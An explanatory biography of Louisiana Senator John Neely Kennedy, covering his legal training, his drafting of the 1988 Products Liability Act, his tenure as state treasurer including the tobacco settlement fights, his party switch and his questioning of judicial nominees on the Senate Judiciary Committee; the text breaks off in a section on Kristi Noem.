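# Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana: Career and Judiciary Committee Role

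## Education, law practice and early state posts, 1969–1999

John Neely Kennedy is an American lawyer and politician who has represented Louisiana in the United States Senate since January 2017. He began his career as a Democrat and became a Republican in 2007. Before joining the Senate, he was special counsel and cabinet secretary to Governor Buddy Roemer (1988–1992), head of the state's Department of Revenue (1996–1999) and state treasurer (2000–2017). He sits on the Senate Judiciary Committee, which examines nominees for federal judgeships and oversees the Justice Department and several areas of law. He is not related to the Massachusetts family of President John F. Kennedy.

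### Training, practice and writing

Kennedy was born in Centreville, Mississippi, and grew up in Zachary, Louisiana, where he finished high school in 1969. He studied political science, philosophy and economics at Vanderbilt University. He received his BA magna cum laude in 1973 and was president of his senior class, according to *Getting to know John Neely Kennedy*, published by his Senate office.

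He then earned his law degree (JD) from the University of Virginia School of Law in 1977. He was an executive editor of the *Virginia Law Review*, and his grades put him in the Order of the Coif, an honor society for the top tenth of a law school class. Paul Stephan, who edited the review with him and later became a professor at the school, said in a UVA Law profile that Kennedy was "unambiguously one of the top students in our class." Kennedy recalled in the same profile that a professor asked him in his first year whether a second baseman whose wild throw injures a fan has committed a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. He didn't know, and answered no because the player already had an error against him. As a senator, he would ask judicial nominees similarly basic legal questions.

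Kennedy's last degree was a Bachelor of Civil Law (BCL) from Magdalen College, Oxford, which he earned in 1979 with first class honours, the top grade. Despite its name, the BCL is a postgraduate degree for people who already have a law degree, closer to a master's than a bachelor's, and it mostly covers English common law rather than the code-based "civil law" of continental Europe. His teachers included Rupert Cross, an authority on the law of evidence, and J. H. C. Morris, who wrote on how courts decide which country's law governs a dispute.

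Back in Louisiana he became a partner at Chaffe McCall, a firm with offices in New Orleans and Baton Rouge. He seems to have worked there twice, from 1985 to 1987 and from 1992 to 1996, with his years on Roemer's staff in between. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles politicians' biographies, instead lists a single partnership from 1984 to 1995, which would overlap with the state job. From 2002 to 2016, while he was treasurer, he taught as an adjunct professor at Louisiana State University's law school.

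Kennedy has published five law articles and a book. The first article, in the *Akron Law Review* in 1977, dealt with job bias and the Federal Power Commission. The next four were about tort law. One, from 1987, covered strict liability and the sharing of fault between the parties, and the other three covered the Louisiana Products Liability Act of 1988, which he helped write. His book, *Louisiana State Constitutional Law*, came out in 2012.

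### The Louisiana Products Liability Act

Roemer hired Kennedy as special counsel in 1988 and gave him two priorities, changes to tort law and to campaign finance. The tort bill was a response to the Louisiana Supreme Court's 1986 ruling in *Halphen v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp.*, an asbestos case. The federal appeals court handling the suit had asked the state court whether Louisiana law allowed a manufacturer to be held liable for a danger that it did not know about, and could not reasonably have known about, when it made the product. The state court ruled that a manufacturer could be liable if the product was "unreasonably dangerous per se", meaning that a reasonable person would judge the danger it in fact posed to outweigh its usefulness.

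The category was hard to limit. Garner (1990), in *The Louisiana 1988 Products Liability Reform Act*, describes a case in which a two-year-old put a finger into the gap beside a moving escalator. An appeals court held that the escalator was unreasonably dangerous per se, although it met the national escalator standard. The state supreme court rejected that reasoning but still held the defendants liable because they could have foreseen the injury. The Fifth Circuit later recounted that in November 1987, plaintiffs suing American Tobacco amended their complaint to argue that tobacco itself was unreasonably dangerous per se.

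Kennedy presented the governor's bill to a committee of the Louisiana House on June 7, 1988. He testified that Roemer had told him to draft something fair to both plaintiffs and defendants, in line with "mainstream product liability law in the United States". The legislature passed the bill as Act 64, and it took effect on September 1. In an author's note to a later article, Kennedy (1994) wrote that he had "helped draft" the Act and had been the administration's chief spokesperson for it.

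The Act makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a characteristic of its product if that characteristic makes the product "unreasonably dangerous" and the damage arose from a use the manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated. Under the statutory text reproduced in Justia's *Manufacturer responsibility and burden of proof* (2006), a product is unreasonably dangerous "if and only if" it meets one of four tests.

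- Construction or composition: the ladder left the factory materially different from the maker's specifications or from other ladders of the same model. One rung, say, is thinner than it should be. Justia's *Unreasonably dangerous in construction or composition* (2006) has the full definition, and the maker's knowledge plays no part in it.
- Design: the ladder is exactly as the maker intended, but the plan was bad. Here the injured person has to show that an alternative design existed which could have prevented the injury. The likelihood and gravity of the harm must also outweigh the burden of adopting that design and any loss of usefulness, under the test in Justia's *Unreasonably dangerous in design* (2021).
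- Warning: the maker did not provide an adequate warning about the product.
- Express warranty: the maker promised that the ladder would hold 300 pounds, and it does not.

The injured person must prove all of this. A construction fault must have existed when the ladder left the maker's control, not just on the day of the fall. For design and warnings, the danger must have existed at that earlier point or, according to FindLaw's *Manufacturer responsibility and burden of proof*, have come from an alteration the maker could reasonably have anticipated.

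The "state of the art" defense is the part of the Act aimed most directly at *Halphen*. A manufacturer sued over a design or a missing warning can escape liability by proving that it could not have known of the danger, or of the safer design, given the scientific and technological knowledge reasonably available at the time. In design cases it can also argue that the alternative was not economically practical. Garner considered the manufacturer's burden of proof very heavy. Finally, the Act bars injured people from suing manufacturers on any theory it does not list. This limited an older way of suing under the sales articles of Louisiana's Civil Code, in which courts had presumed that a manufacturer knew of the defects in its goods.

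So manufacturers gained, especially those whose products had no safer version. Asbestos is the clearest case because nobody designed it, which makes an alternative design hard to point to. A worker who fell ill would probably have to rely on the lack of a warning, and the maker could reply that nobody knew of the danger at the time. People hurt by hazards that science had not yet discovered lost the claim that *Halphen* had given them, a much greater loss than that of people hurt by a badly made item. The Fifth Circuit (1994) noted that the Act did not apply retroactively and used the older case law for events before 1988.

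The administration's side had also promised jobs to the public. Wayne Fontana, who chaired the state's Liability Task Force, told the committee that Louisiana had lost 55,000 manufacturing jobs since 1981 and that the bill was one of the steps needed to revive the economy. Representative Robert Garrity was not persuaded. He said he had heard plenty about the collapse of the oil industry but never that product liability law had put anyone out of work. A more technical problem also came up at the hearing. An injury is usually governed by the law of the place where it happens, so a factory that moved to Louisiana would still face Wisconsin law when its product hurt someone in Wisconsin, and a Wisconsin factory already faced *Halphen* when its product hurt someone in Louisiana. When Garrity pressed him, Fontana conceded that the bill would not bring in "tons of jobs".

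Garrity's point seems right. If the place of injury decides the law, the change helped every company selling in Louisiana, wherever it made its goods, and disadvantaged people injured in the state. Garner, who thought *Halphen* was plainly wrong and welcomed the Act, also expected its economic effects to be modest. The Act would make liability more predictable but would not revive the state's economy, and it would lower insurance premiums at most for local manufacturers who did all their business in Louisiana.

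Kennedy argued for the statute to fellow lawyers in *A Primer on the Louisiana Products Liability Act* (Kennedy, 1989). He said it would make the doctrine clearer and more certain, and would balance an injured person's right to compensation against a manufacturer's right to a fair judgment. The Louisiana Law Review (1989) published the article in January, four months after the Act took effect, so it was not part of the campaign to pass the bill. His 1994 article addressed the narrower question of whether courts should judge a product's danger by what an ordinary consumer would expect of it.

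The Act still governs such suits. In *Pellecer v. Werner*, the family of a handyman who died after falling from an extension ladder in 2019 sued the ladder companies under the Act, and the Louisiana Supreme Court gave judgment for the companies.

### Other work for Roemer, and the 1991 race

Louisiana had until then set no limit on what an individual could give a candidate. Roemer put Kennedy in charge of the effort to change that, and the resulting law capped individual contributions to candidates for statewide office at $5,000. Kennedy also led a third project, an attempt to merge the state's four public university boards into one. He called the merger fundamental to the universities' quality and desegregation. It failed by one vote, and he was still asking for it twenty years later.

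Roemer also made him secretary of the cabinet, but the date is uncertain. Vote Smart gives 1990, and other accounts give 1991. The biography from the Office of Senator John Kennedy and the congressional directory entry in Voteview's *KENNEDY, John Neely (1951-)* give no year.

Kennedy first ran for office in 1991, as a Democrat for attorney general. Louisiana held the race as an open primary, in which candidates of all parties run on one ballot. A candidate who wins a majority takes the office. Otherwise the top two go to a runoff, even if they belong to the same party. Kennedy, at 39 the youngest candidate, finished third and was eliminated.

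| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Ieyoub | 447,457 | 31% |
| Ben Bagert | 313,143 | 22% |
| John Kennedy | 288,382 | 20% |

Kennedy missed the runoff by fewer than 25,000 votes. Roemer, who had switched to the Republicans late in his term, also finished third in his race that year, according to 64 Parishes, an encyclopedia of Louisiana. Kennedy went back to Chaffe McCall.

### The Department of Revenue, 1996–1999

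Kennedy managed Roemer's unsuccessful 1995 campaign to regain the governorship. The winner, Mike Foster, nonetheless appointed Kennedy secretary of revenue in January 1996. The secretary runs the agency that assesses and collects state taxes and can ask the legislature, which sets the rates, to change the rules for assessment and collection. Most of Kennedy's work as secretary concerned how the state treated taxpayers. In 1997, for example, the legislature gave taxpayers 30 days instead of 15 to answer an initial audit assessment and allowed the department to accept credit card payments (Louisiana Department of Revenue, 1997).

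The best known of these measures is the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, Act 136 of 1998, which Kennedy had pushed for. The Louisiana Department of Revenue's newsletter *Tax Topics* (1998) lists all twenty rights. Some concern courtesy, such as forms in plain English and prompt answers to questions. Many others refer to protections already in the statutes, such as the confidentiality of tax records. A few limit the department. It may not pay or promote staff according to how much tax they bill or collect, and it must try other methods of collection before seizing property, unless it thinks the taxpayer is about to move the assets out of the state. The list also includes two ways to fight an assessment, either appealing to the Board of Tax Appeals without paying first or suing in district court after paying the full amount under protest. The list is still in the state's statutes, as FindLaw's *Taxpayer's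 Bill of Rights* shows.

A companion law created a tax amnesty for the last three months of 1998. People who came forward paid the tax they owed and half the interest, with no penalty or prosecution. Some 5,457 taxpayers applied, compared with 77 who had received amnesty in the previous program, in 1987, according to the Louisiana Department of Revenue (1999). Kennedy called it a "huge success". It was by number of people, but it had raised only about $1.14 million by mid-February 1999, on an unaudited count, partly because the law excluded anyone who owed more than $500 and had already received a notice from the department. In November 1999, after Kennedy had left, a jury awarded the state far more, $25.2 million in taxes, interest and penalties, in a single corporate case that carried his name, *Kennedy v. Tennessee Gas Pipeline*. The Louisiana Department of Revenue (2000) reported that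 it was the first Louisiana tax case decided by a jury.

Kennedy also introduced TeleFile, which let people file a state tax return by calling a toll-free number. The department sent instructions to 593,000 taxpayers, and 61,000 of them, about one in ten, filed by telephone in the first year. Calls averaged eight minutes. His successor, Brett Crawford, kept the service.

Kennedy's longest-lasting project at the department was the unclaimed property program. When a bank account, utility deposit or block of shares goes untouched for years, the company holding it must turn it over to the state, which keeps it for the owner. The department was holding money for nearly 500,000 people. Kennedy set up a website where people could search for their names, and his staff took the search to shopping malls. At one event at the Lakeside Mall in Metairie, shoppers claimed more than $365,000. Kennedy left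 the department in April 1999, was elected treasurer later that year, and had the program moved to his new office.

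## State treasurer and the path to the Senate, 2000–2016

Kennedy became treasurer by defeating the incumbent, fellow Democrat Ken Duncan, in the open primary of October 23, 1999. He received 621,796 votes to Duncan's 497,319, and his 55.6% share was enough to avoid a runoff. He took office in January 2000 and stayed for 17 years. He ran unopposed in 2003, 2007 and 2011, and in 2015 he beat his only challenger with 80% of the vote.

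### What a Louisiana treasurer controls

The treasurer looks after the state's money but does not decide how to spend it. The treasurer manages unclaimed property and the state's investments, which are worth several billion dollars. The treasurer also chairs the State Bond Commission, which approves borrowing by the state and by local governments, according to The Bond Buyer's *Louisiana's Treasurer Launches U.S. Senate Bid*. The governor proposes the budget, with the help of an appointee called the commissioner of administration, and the legislature passes it.

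When Kennedy thought a governor was spending too much, he mostly had to argue in public. In 2006 Kennedy, then a Democrat like Governor Kathleen Blanco, sent her a six-page list of budget items, worth more than $9 million, that she could strike with her line-item veto. He complained that many of the recipients did not appear to be government bodies. Under her Republican successor, Bobby Jindal, he sat on a commission on streamlining government, called it "way too tentative" and promoted his own 24-point savings plan. Jindal answered that Kennedy could streamline his own department. But the treasurer's office had only about 80 employees and a budget of some $10 million, so cuts there could not have saved the state much.

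Borrowing was different because Kennedy had a vote on it and a say over the agenda. The best-known case before the tobacco fights was a proposed $135 million sugar mill in Bunkie. Blanco, the agriculture commissioner Bob Odom and the Senate president Donald Hines all wanted the state to back it, and Kennedy led the opposition that defeated it. *U.S. Senate Race*, Barrow's Times-Picayune profile from the 2008 campaign, reported Kennedy's argument that Hines and Odom had never adequately justified the project in writing. Hines still considered it a safe investment that would have helped cane farmers, and said Kennedy "did that for attention". Kennedy had been quieter in 2003, when the commission approved a similar $45 million mill in Lacassine.

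### Unclaimed property and refinancing

Kennedy drafted the bill that moved unclaimed property to the treasurer's office, and he kept up the visits to shopping malls. Over his tenure the program returned about $400 million to some 600,000 people, or roughly $670 each. Recipients included former governor Mike Foster, the football player Archie Manning and the actor John Goodman. About $45 million of the money the office found was unpaid death benefits. Kennedy also persuaded the legislature to use unclaimed money for a $200 million fund to repay construction bonds for Interstate 49. The unclaimed property program was probably his clearest success as treasurer, because it was within his powers and gave people money that already belonged to them.

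His record on refinancing is harder to judge. When interest rates fall, a government can issue new bonds at the lower rate and use the proceeds to pay off old ones. Kennedy told the legislature in 2004 that he could save more than $1.4 billion this way, and complained that Blanco had not answered several letters about it. By 2013 he said he had "refinanced virtually all of the state's debt". Accounts of his tenure credit him with saving more than $600 million by the end of 2014, less than half of his 2004 figure, and another $109 million over 26 years by refinancing a $649 million highway loan in 2015. Much of the savings came from falling interest rates, which any treasurer could have used, and he needed governors and legislators to agree to each deal.

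Kennedy fought with Jindal over one of those deals in 2014. He held up the bond deal, which included $229 million of refinancing, because he thought the administration's accounting might violate federal anti-fraud laws. He accused the administration of "check kiting", by which he meant using money from the new year's budget to cover the old year's bills. Jindal's staff said Kennedy was "unnecessarily holding up" construction projects around the state. The two sides compromised, the deal went ahead, and the state saved $12 million.

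### The tobacco settlement: the 2001 sale and Blanco's plan

In 1998 the major cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states, including Louisiana, by agreeing to make annual payments toward the cost of treating smokers. The companies must pay for as long as they exist, and the amount depends on how many cigarettes Americans buy.

A state that wants cash sooner can sell part of this income. A corporation set up by the state issues bonds, gives the state the proceeds, and repays investors from the settlement payments as they arrive. Once it has paid off the bonds, the income returns to the state. Louisiana sold 60% of its share this way in 2001. It received $1.2 billion and pledged $2.4 billion of its first 25 years of payments, according to *New "state report" on Louisiana released* (Glantz, 2020).

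Kennedy supported that sale and helped oversee it. He worried that lawsuits would bankrupt the tobacco companies, and he compared the state to someone who inherits $4.4 billion, all of it in Philip Morris stock, and ought to diversify. The state put the proceeds into a trust fund and spent only the earnings, on health care, education and a college scholarship program called TOPS.

He was also willing to raise more cash from that 60% in an emergency. After Hurricane Katrina, he announced a plan to refinance the 2001 bonds, extend their repayment by five years to 2025, and lend up to $270 million of the proceeds to small businesses (Klotz, 2005, *Louisiana To Refinance Tobacco Bonds*).

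In 2007 Blanco proposed selling the other 40%. Houma Times (2007) reported that her fiscal adviser, Jerry Luke LeBlanc, took the idea to the tobacco corporation's board in March, where it passed 8–1, with Kennedy casting the only vote against it. Kennedy argued that a glut of tobacco bonds would hold down the price and that the state needed to study the matter first.

Blanco's argument for the sale resembled the one Kennedy had made in 2001. The roughly $1 billion would go into trust funds for education, health care and coastal protection, and the state would no longer have to worry about the tobacco companies going bankrupt. LeBlanc added that $330 million of it could go to coastal projects and attract $1 billion in federal matching funds. Kennedy replied that the state would give up $3.5 billion in exchange for $1 billion. The State Bond Commission and the legislature's budget committee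 approved the sale anyway. Blanco dropped it as a vote of the full legislature approached, saying the bond market might improve (Houma Times, *Blanco backs off sale of tobacco settlement money*, 2007). Anti-smoking groups had also opposed the sale, and other critics said a state with a record budget did not need the cash.

Kennedy's comparison was too harsh on Blanco. The unsold share brought in about $55 million a year in 2015, and at that rate it would take more than 60 years to collect $3.5 billion. His point about timing was better, because the state had already hedged most of its risk and so could wait for a good price.

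### Jindal's 2015 plan

Jindal returned to the settlement twice. In 2013 his administration refinanced the existing tobacco bonds. His commissioner of administration, Kristy Nichols, estimated that this would save about $140 million over three years, according to KPEL's *Lawmakers Agree To Refinance Louisiana's Tobacco Bonds*. Kennedy objected that the money would only fill a budget gap, and he thought the state had sold at a bad time. Nichols cited advice from Citigroup, the bank handling the sale, that waiting would mean competing with many other bonds.

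In early 2015, the state faced a $1.6 billion shortfall. Oil prices had fallen, and Jindal had pledged not to raise taxes. Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Rates Louisiana's $335MM GO Bonds 'AA'; Outlook Stable* described a "long-standing trend" that included reliance on one-time fixes. In February, Citigroup gave state officials a 62-slide presentation on raising money under budget pressure, with tobacco bonds as a main option. On March 13, Jindal's office announced four appointments to the tobacco corporation's board, which met four days later to consider selling the remaining 40%, according to ProPublica's *Another Big Tobacco Bond Deal, Cajun Style*.

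At the meeting, Kennedy complained that the administration had picked its bankers and advisers without competitive bids, and said that half an hour of slides was not due diligence on a $700 million transaction. According to WRKF's *Plan to Cash Out Tobacco Settlement Advances* (2015), he also said the legislature would spend the money "as fast as green grass through a goose". Chuck Kleckley, the House speaker, answered that the plan still needed many approvals before the session ended in June. Asset Securitization Report's *Louisiana Panel OKs $875M in Tobacco Bonds* reported that staff told the board there was no time for bidding. The board approved the plan 12–1.

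The public argument was mostly about two numbers: $751 million now, or $1.2 billion over time. In a newspaper column that April, Kennedy (2015) explained that the larger number was the $751 million plus $475 million in interest. A dollar in 2035 is worth less than a dollar today, though, so the gap between the totals says little about whether the price was fair. That depends on how fast the state would have repaid the money. The state never sold the bonds, so there is no final payment schedule, and published estimates of the length varied. Observer-Reporter's *La. governor* gave 20 to 25 years, ProPublica gave nearly 30, and Kennedy said the state had until 2054. If the state had repaid about $1.226 billion in equal yearly amounts, the implied interest rates would be:

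| Repayment period | Yearly payment | Implied interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 22 years | $55 million | 4.7% |
| 30 years | $41 million | 3.5% |
| 39 years (to 2054) | $31 million | 2.7% |

The top row is probably closest to what would have happened. It uses all the income from the unsold share, about $55 million a year, which is 40% of the $138 million Louisiana expected for 2015, according to The Washington Times (2015). Its rate also fits the market. When the state refinanced its tobacco bonds in 2013, investors received from 1.27% on the shortest bonds to 5.30% on the longest, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Louisiana Prices Delayed Tobacco Bond Refi*. A rate of 2.7% over 39 years looks too low, and 2054 may simply have been the final deadline.

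At a discount rate of 4.7% a year, $751 million was a reasonable price for the 22 years of payments. The offer was too low at a 3% rate, which values the payments at about $885 million today, but looks good at 6%, which values them at about $665 million. A higher rate makes sense for anyone who expects smoking to collapse, which was Nichols's argument. She called the sale a hedge against falling tobacco use and wanted to act while interest rates were low, according to Biz New Orleans' *Treasurer Opposes Jindal Tobacco Settlement Sale Proposal*.

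Kennedy also wrote that the deal would saddle children and grandchildren with $1.2 billion in debt. This wasn't quite right, because by law the bonds are not a debt of the state, and investors can collect only from the tobacco corporation's own funds. If the cigarette companies failed, the investors would bear the loss. Later residents did stand to lose the tobacco income.

His stronger argument was that the state would spend the cash, whereas in 2001 it had saved the proceeds. It would spend roughly $100 million a year and run out within about eight years. Half of the annual spending would replace the settlement income the state had just sold, and half would be new money for TOPS. The state would then go without the $55 million a year until the corporation had repaid the bonds. Nichols hoped that the state would have paid off the 2001 bonds by then, bringing that larger income back into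 the budget.

Kennedy doubted that the cash would last even eight years. He told Louisiana Voice, a blog hostile to Jindal, that lawmakers could put bond money into TOPS and spend the ordinary state money that had been paying for it elsewhere (*Bobby Jindal finds another asset to sell*, 2015). The administration wanted to spread the money out, and Nichols said it would not support a sale if the legislature wanted to spend faster. The bill for the sale, Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 689* (2015), required lawmakers to move ordinary state money into a scholarship reserve as the bond money came in, and to spend the reserve in stages until 2023. With proceeds of $750 million, the reserve would have received about $430 million. But Jindal was leaving office within a year, and a later legislature could have changed the law.

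Kennedy wrote in his column that he had "no idea" whether the state needed to sell, because nobody had gathered data on smoking trends or the companies' finances. If the state did sell, he wanted the money in a trust fund, as in 2001.

Kennedy finally used his one real power and refused to put the sale on the Bond Commission's agenda. Nichols accused him of ignoring the process set out in law. House Bill 689 would have forced the chairman to schedule the request at or before the next regular meeting, but it died after going to committee. Kennedy said he would schedule a vote if legislative leaders wanted one, but that most legislators he had talked to "would rather drink weed killer". Biz New Orleans' *Jindal's Tobacco Settlement Sale Proposal Hits Resistance* reported that the Senate president, John Alario, called the sale "a worst-case scenario". Kennedy delayed the plan, but legislators'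 lack of interest probably did more to kill it. Lawmakers closed the gap partly by cutting back tax breaks.

The tobacco payments did not collapse in the following years. Under the next attorney general, the state received about $137.5 million in one year, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Jeff Landry Announces $137 Million Tobacco Payment to Louisiana*. That was almost the same as the $138 million it had been due in 2015, not adjusted for inflation.

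### The change of party and three Senate races

Kennedy first ran for the US Senate in 2004, as a Democrat, when John Breaux retired. He endorsed John Kerry for president and ran to the left of the other leading Democrat, Congressman Chris John. He finished third with 14.9% of the vote. Republican David Vitter won 51% and took the seat without a runoff.

On August 27, 2007, two months after Blanco gave up on the tobacco sale, Kennedy became a Republican. He told supporters by email that the officials who had embraced his ideas in recent years were "primarily Republicans", and cited "bedrock principles" that he thought fitted the Republican Party better. The email did not mention the Senate, but President Bush's strategist Karl Rove had been urging him to switch and run against Mary Landrieu, according to Roll Call's *Louisiana Treasurer Sets Up Likely Battle With Landrieu* (2007). Vitter,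 who had beaten him three years earlier, helped persuade him. State party sources told CBS News that he switched to prepare for the race against Landrieu.

The state Republican chairman, Roger Villere, welcomed Kennedy as an essential part of the team that would "transform Louisiana". CenLamar's *John N. Kennedy Looks to Bush to Help Fundraise for Struggling Campaign* (2008), a post on a local blog, called the party switch "bizarrely opportunistic". The Democratic Party chairman, Chris Whittington, remembered him as someone who rarely came to party functions. The switch left Democrats no time to find an opponent for that fall's treasurer's race, Houma Times reported, and Kennedy won his third term by default.

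Kennedy's supporters described him as an independent watchdog who would take on whichever party was in charge. But some of his positions had changed. He had supported abortion rights in 1991 and now criticized *Roe v. Wade*. He said he had changed his mind before the 2004 race, mostly because he had become a father. He said of the Kerry endorsement, "I was uncomfortable from the beginning." He maintained that his core belief in low taxes and careful spending had never changed.

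The critics were probably right about the timing of his party switch, since he announced a run against Landrieu about three months later. But he had quarreled with Blanco before the switch and later fought a Republican governor over the same kind of budgeting, so his views on state finances seem to have changed little.

Kennedy began the 2008 campaign with a poll he had commissioned, which showed him beating Landrieu 45% to 38%, according to Roll Call (2007). Landrieu, a former state treasurer, argued that Louisiana needed her seniority. Kennedy asked whether her clout had educated anyone's children. Breaux, who backed Landrieu, warned that Senate leaders of either party would dislike a "bombastic" colleague, while Roemer said people were tired of business as usual. Landrieu won, 52.1% to 45.7%.

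After Vitter lost the 2015 governor's race and decided to leave the Senate, Kennedy entered the race for his seat in January 2016, saying he was "sick of the waste" and "sick of the debt". He came first in an open primary against more than 20 other candidates and faced Foster Campbell, a Democrat, in a December 10 runoff. President-elect Donald Trump campaigned for Kennedy the day before the runoff. Kennedy won by 536,204 votes to 347,813, or 61% to 39%. He lost Orleans Parish and East Baton Rouge, where he grew up, but easily carried Bossier, Campbell's home parish. On January 3, 2017, he resigned as treasurer and took his seat in the Senate.

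## His seat on the Senate Judiciary Committee

Kennedy joined the Judiciary Committee within weeks of reaching the Senate. Its chairman, Chuck Grassley, welcomed him as a new member on January 24, 2017 (*Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, 2017). As treasurer, Kennedy had mostly argued with governors through letters and the press, but on the committee he questions nominees and cabinet secretaries in person, and they have to answer on camera.

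### How the committee works

Besides vetting nominees, the committee handles bills on eighteen subjects, including constitutional amendments, immigration, antitrust, copyright and national holidays, according to its *Report on the Activities of the Committee on the Judiciary* (2025). Subcommittees hold their own hearings on parts of this work. Any member of the full committee can sit in, but only subcommittee members can vote.

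At a judicial nominee's hearing, each senator has a round of questions, usually about five minutes for lower-court nominees, and can send written questions afterward. The committee then votes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Committee on the Judiciary, Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26 still lets any member delay that vote by at least a week. To send a nominee to the full Senate, a majority of the committee must be in the room and a majority of those present must vote yes. In 2023–24 Democrats held 11 seats and Republicans 10, so a single Democrat could block a nominee whom every Republican opposed. The full Senate can still take a nominee from the committee, as it did with Ketanji Brown Jackson in 2022 after the committee split 11–11.

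By custom, the committee chairman does not advance a nominee for a district court, where federal trials take place, until both senators from the nominee's home state have returned a blue slip of paper giving their assent. Since late 2017, chairmen of both parties have advanced appeals court nominees without that assent. Kennedy defends the blue slip for district courts, although President Trump pressed Chairman Grassley in 2025 to abandon it. The custom gives senators of the minority party a say over judges in their own states, but it also lets one senator block a nominee without giving a reason. It makes it hard for any president to fill a district judgeship in Louisiana without Kennedy's assent.

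### Subcommittees

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) listed Kennedy on five subcommittees in his second year. He was on three in its list for 2019–20, and on four in each of the last two Congresses. The committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* lists the most recent assignments.

| Period | Subcommittees (names shortened) |
|---|---|
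| 2018 | Constitution; crime and terrorism; border security; federal courts and oversight; privacy and technology |
| 2019–20 | Crime and terrorism; border security; federal courts and oversight |
| 2023–24 | Federal courts and oversight (ranking member); criminal justice and counterterrorism; human rights; privacy and technology |
| 2025–26 | Federal courts and oversight; border security; Constitution; privacy and technology |

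Kennedy was the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the federal courts subcommittee in 2023–24, and seems to have held that position in the previous Congress too. The job suited him as a tort lawyer and former treasurer, because the subcommittee deals with rules of evidence, liability law and government waste. But when Republicans regained the majority in 2025, Ted Cruz of Texas became the subcommittee's chairman. Kennedy chairs no Judiciary subcommittee, and his influence on the committee has come mostly from his questioning at hearings. In 2023, he questioned AI executives as a member of the privacy and technology subcommittee.

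### Trump's nominees in 2017

Matthew Petersen, a member of the Federal Election Commission, came before the committee on December 13, 2017. Trump had nominated him to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The city has no senators, so there was no blue slip to return. Kennedy asked the five nominees at the table whether any had never tried a case to verdict, and only Petersen raised his hand.

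Kennedy then asked about each kind of litigation experience in turn. Petersen had not tried a jury, civil or criminal case, and he had never argued a motion in court. He had helped with a handful of depositions, the sworn interviews lawyers conduct before trial, but did not believe he had ever taken one alone. When Kennedy asked about legal terms, Petersen could not explain the Daubert standard or define a motion in limine.

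Trial judges routinely apply the Daubert standard and rule on motions in limine. They use the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case about a drug and birth defects, to decide whether a jury may hear an expert witness. The judge considers whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, and whether other scientists in the field accept it. A motion in limine is a request, usually made before trial, for the judge to rule on a piece of evidence before the jury hears it. A defendant might use one to keep an old conviction out of the trial.

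Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the committee, posted a video of the exchange, and it spread quickly. Petersen withdrew within days. He wrote that he had hoped his years of public service would count for more than "my two worst minutes on television".

Two other Trump nominations for district courts failed that same week. Jeff Mateer, a senior lawyer in the Texas attorney general's office, had described transgender children as part of "Satan's plan". Brett Talley, nominated in Alabama, had never tried a case, and the American Bar Association had rated him not qualified. Kennedy publicly opposed both men, but he had voted for Talley in November, when the committee approved the nomination 11–9 with the votes of all its Republicans. He turned against the nomination after news reports that Talley had not disclosed his marriage to a lawyer in the White House counsel's office.

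Grassley then advised the White House to reconsider Mateer and Talley, and it dropped them. His advice probably mattered more than Kennedy's opposition, because a chairman has far more control over whether a nomination advances. Kennedy also voted against Gregory Katsas, a White House lawyer whom Trump had nominated to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the rest of Kennedy's party supported Katsas, and the Senate confirmed him 50–48.

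### Biden's nominees

Kennedy gave President Biden's nominees similar quizzes. On January 25, 2023, he asked Charnelle Bjelkengren, a state trial judge from Spokane, Washington, what Article V of the Constitution does. She said it was not coming to mind. She could not answer his question about Article II either. Article V sets out how to amend the Constitution, and Article II creates the presidency and defines its powers. She also could not define purposivism, an approach to reading laws that gives weight to what the legislature was trying to achieve, or explain a theory about state legislatures' power over federal elections.

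Kennedy told a reporter afterward that some of Biden's nominees had no business being near a park bench, let alone a federal bench. Bjelkengren's nomination stalled in committee, and she eventually withdrew. For much of that year, Democrats had the votes to advance her if they stayed united, so both their reluctance and Kennedy's questions mattered.

Kennedy's quiz was a better test of Petersen than of Bjelkengren. Petersen's answers showed that he lacked courtroom experience, which is hard to make up for on the bench. Bjelkengren was already a judge, and a trial judge can look up how constitutional amendments work. Still, Article II is basic enough that it was fair to hold her answer against her.

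In May 2024, Kennedy questioned Sarah Netburn, a magistrate judge in Manhattan whom Biden had nominated to the district court there. In 2022 she had recommended that the federal prison system move a transgender woman with convictions for sexual crimes against children to a women's prison. Kennedy pressed her at the hearing on the danger to the other prisoners and suggested that her politics had guided her. Netburn answered that she had applied the law to the evidence in the case. A district judge makes the final decision on a magistrate judge's recommendation in such a case.

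The committee rejected Netburn 10–11 that July, the first time it had voted down a Biden nominee. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, joined all ten Republicans. Kennedy's questions drew attention to the prison case, and his supporters credit him with her defeat. But other Republicans attacked the same ruling, and the committee would have advanced her nomination if Ossoff had voted for it.

### Supreme Court votes

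Kennedy has voted on four Supreme Court nominees, each time with most of his party. He supported Neil Gorsuch in 2017, Brett Kavanaugh in 2018 and Amy Coney Barrett in 2020, and opposed Ketanji Brown Jackson in 2022.

Kennedy's questions for Republican presidents' Supreme Court nominees could be gentler than his quizzes for district court nominees. Before Gorsuch's hearing, he said he wanted to know whether the judge knew the name of the person who cleaned his office. He asked Barrett who did the laundry in her house. Kavanaugh's hearing was much more serious because Christine Blasey Ford had accused him of sexual assault, which he denied. Kennedy called Kavanaugh "a legal rock star" but broke with other Republicans by asking that the FBI's findings on the allegation be made public.

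He called Jackson smart and well versed in the law. But he objected that she spoke at length without saying where she thought a judge's power should end, and that her opinions put too little weight on judicial restraint.

### Kristi Noem and the advertising campaign

Kennedy's most consequential questioning of a Trump cabinet member was on March 3, 2026, when Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem testified. Her department had paid for a $220 million advertising campaign telling immigrants in the country illegally to leave. Noem appeared prominently in the ads, once on horseback.

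Months before Kennedy raised the issue, ProPublica reported that the Strategy Group, a Republican consulting firm with close ties to Noem, had secretly worked on the ads. Five senators and two representatives then asked for documents and an investigation. Kennedy added criticism from Noem's own party and a question about what the president had known.

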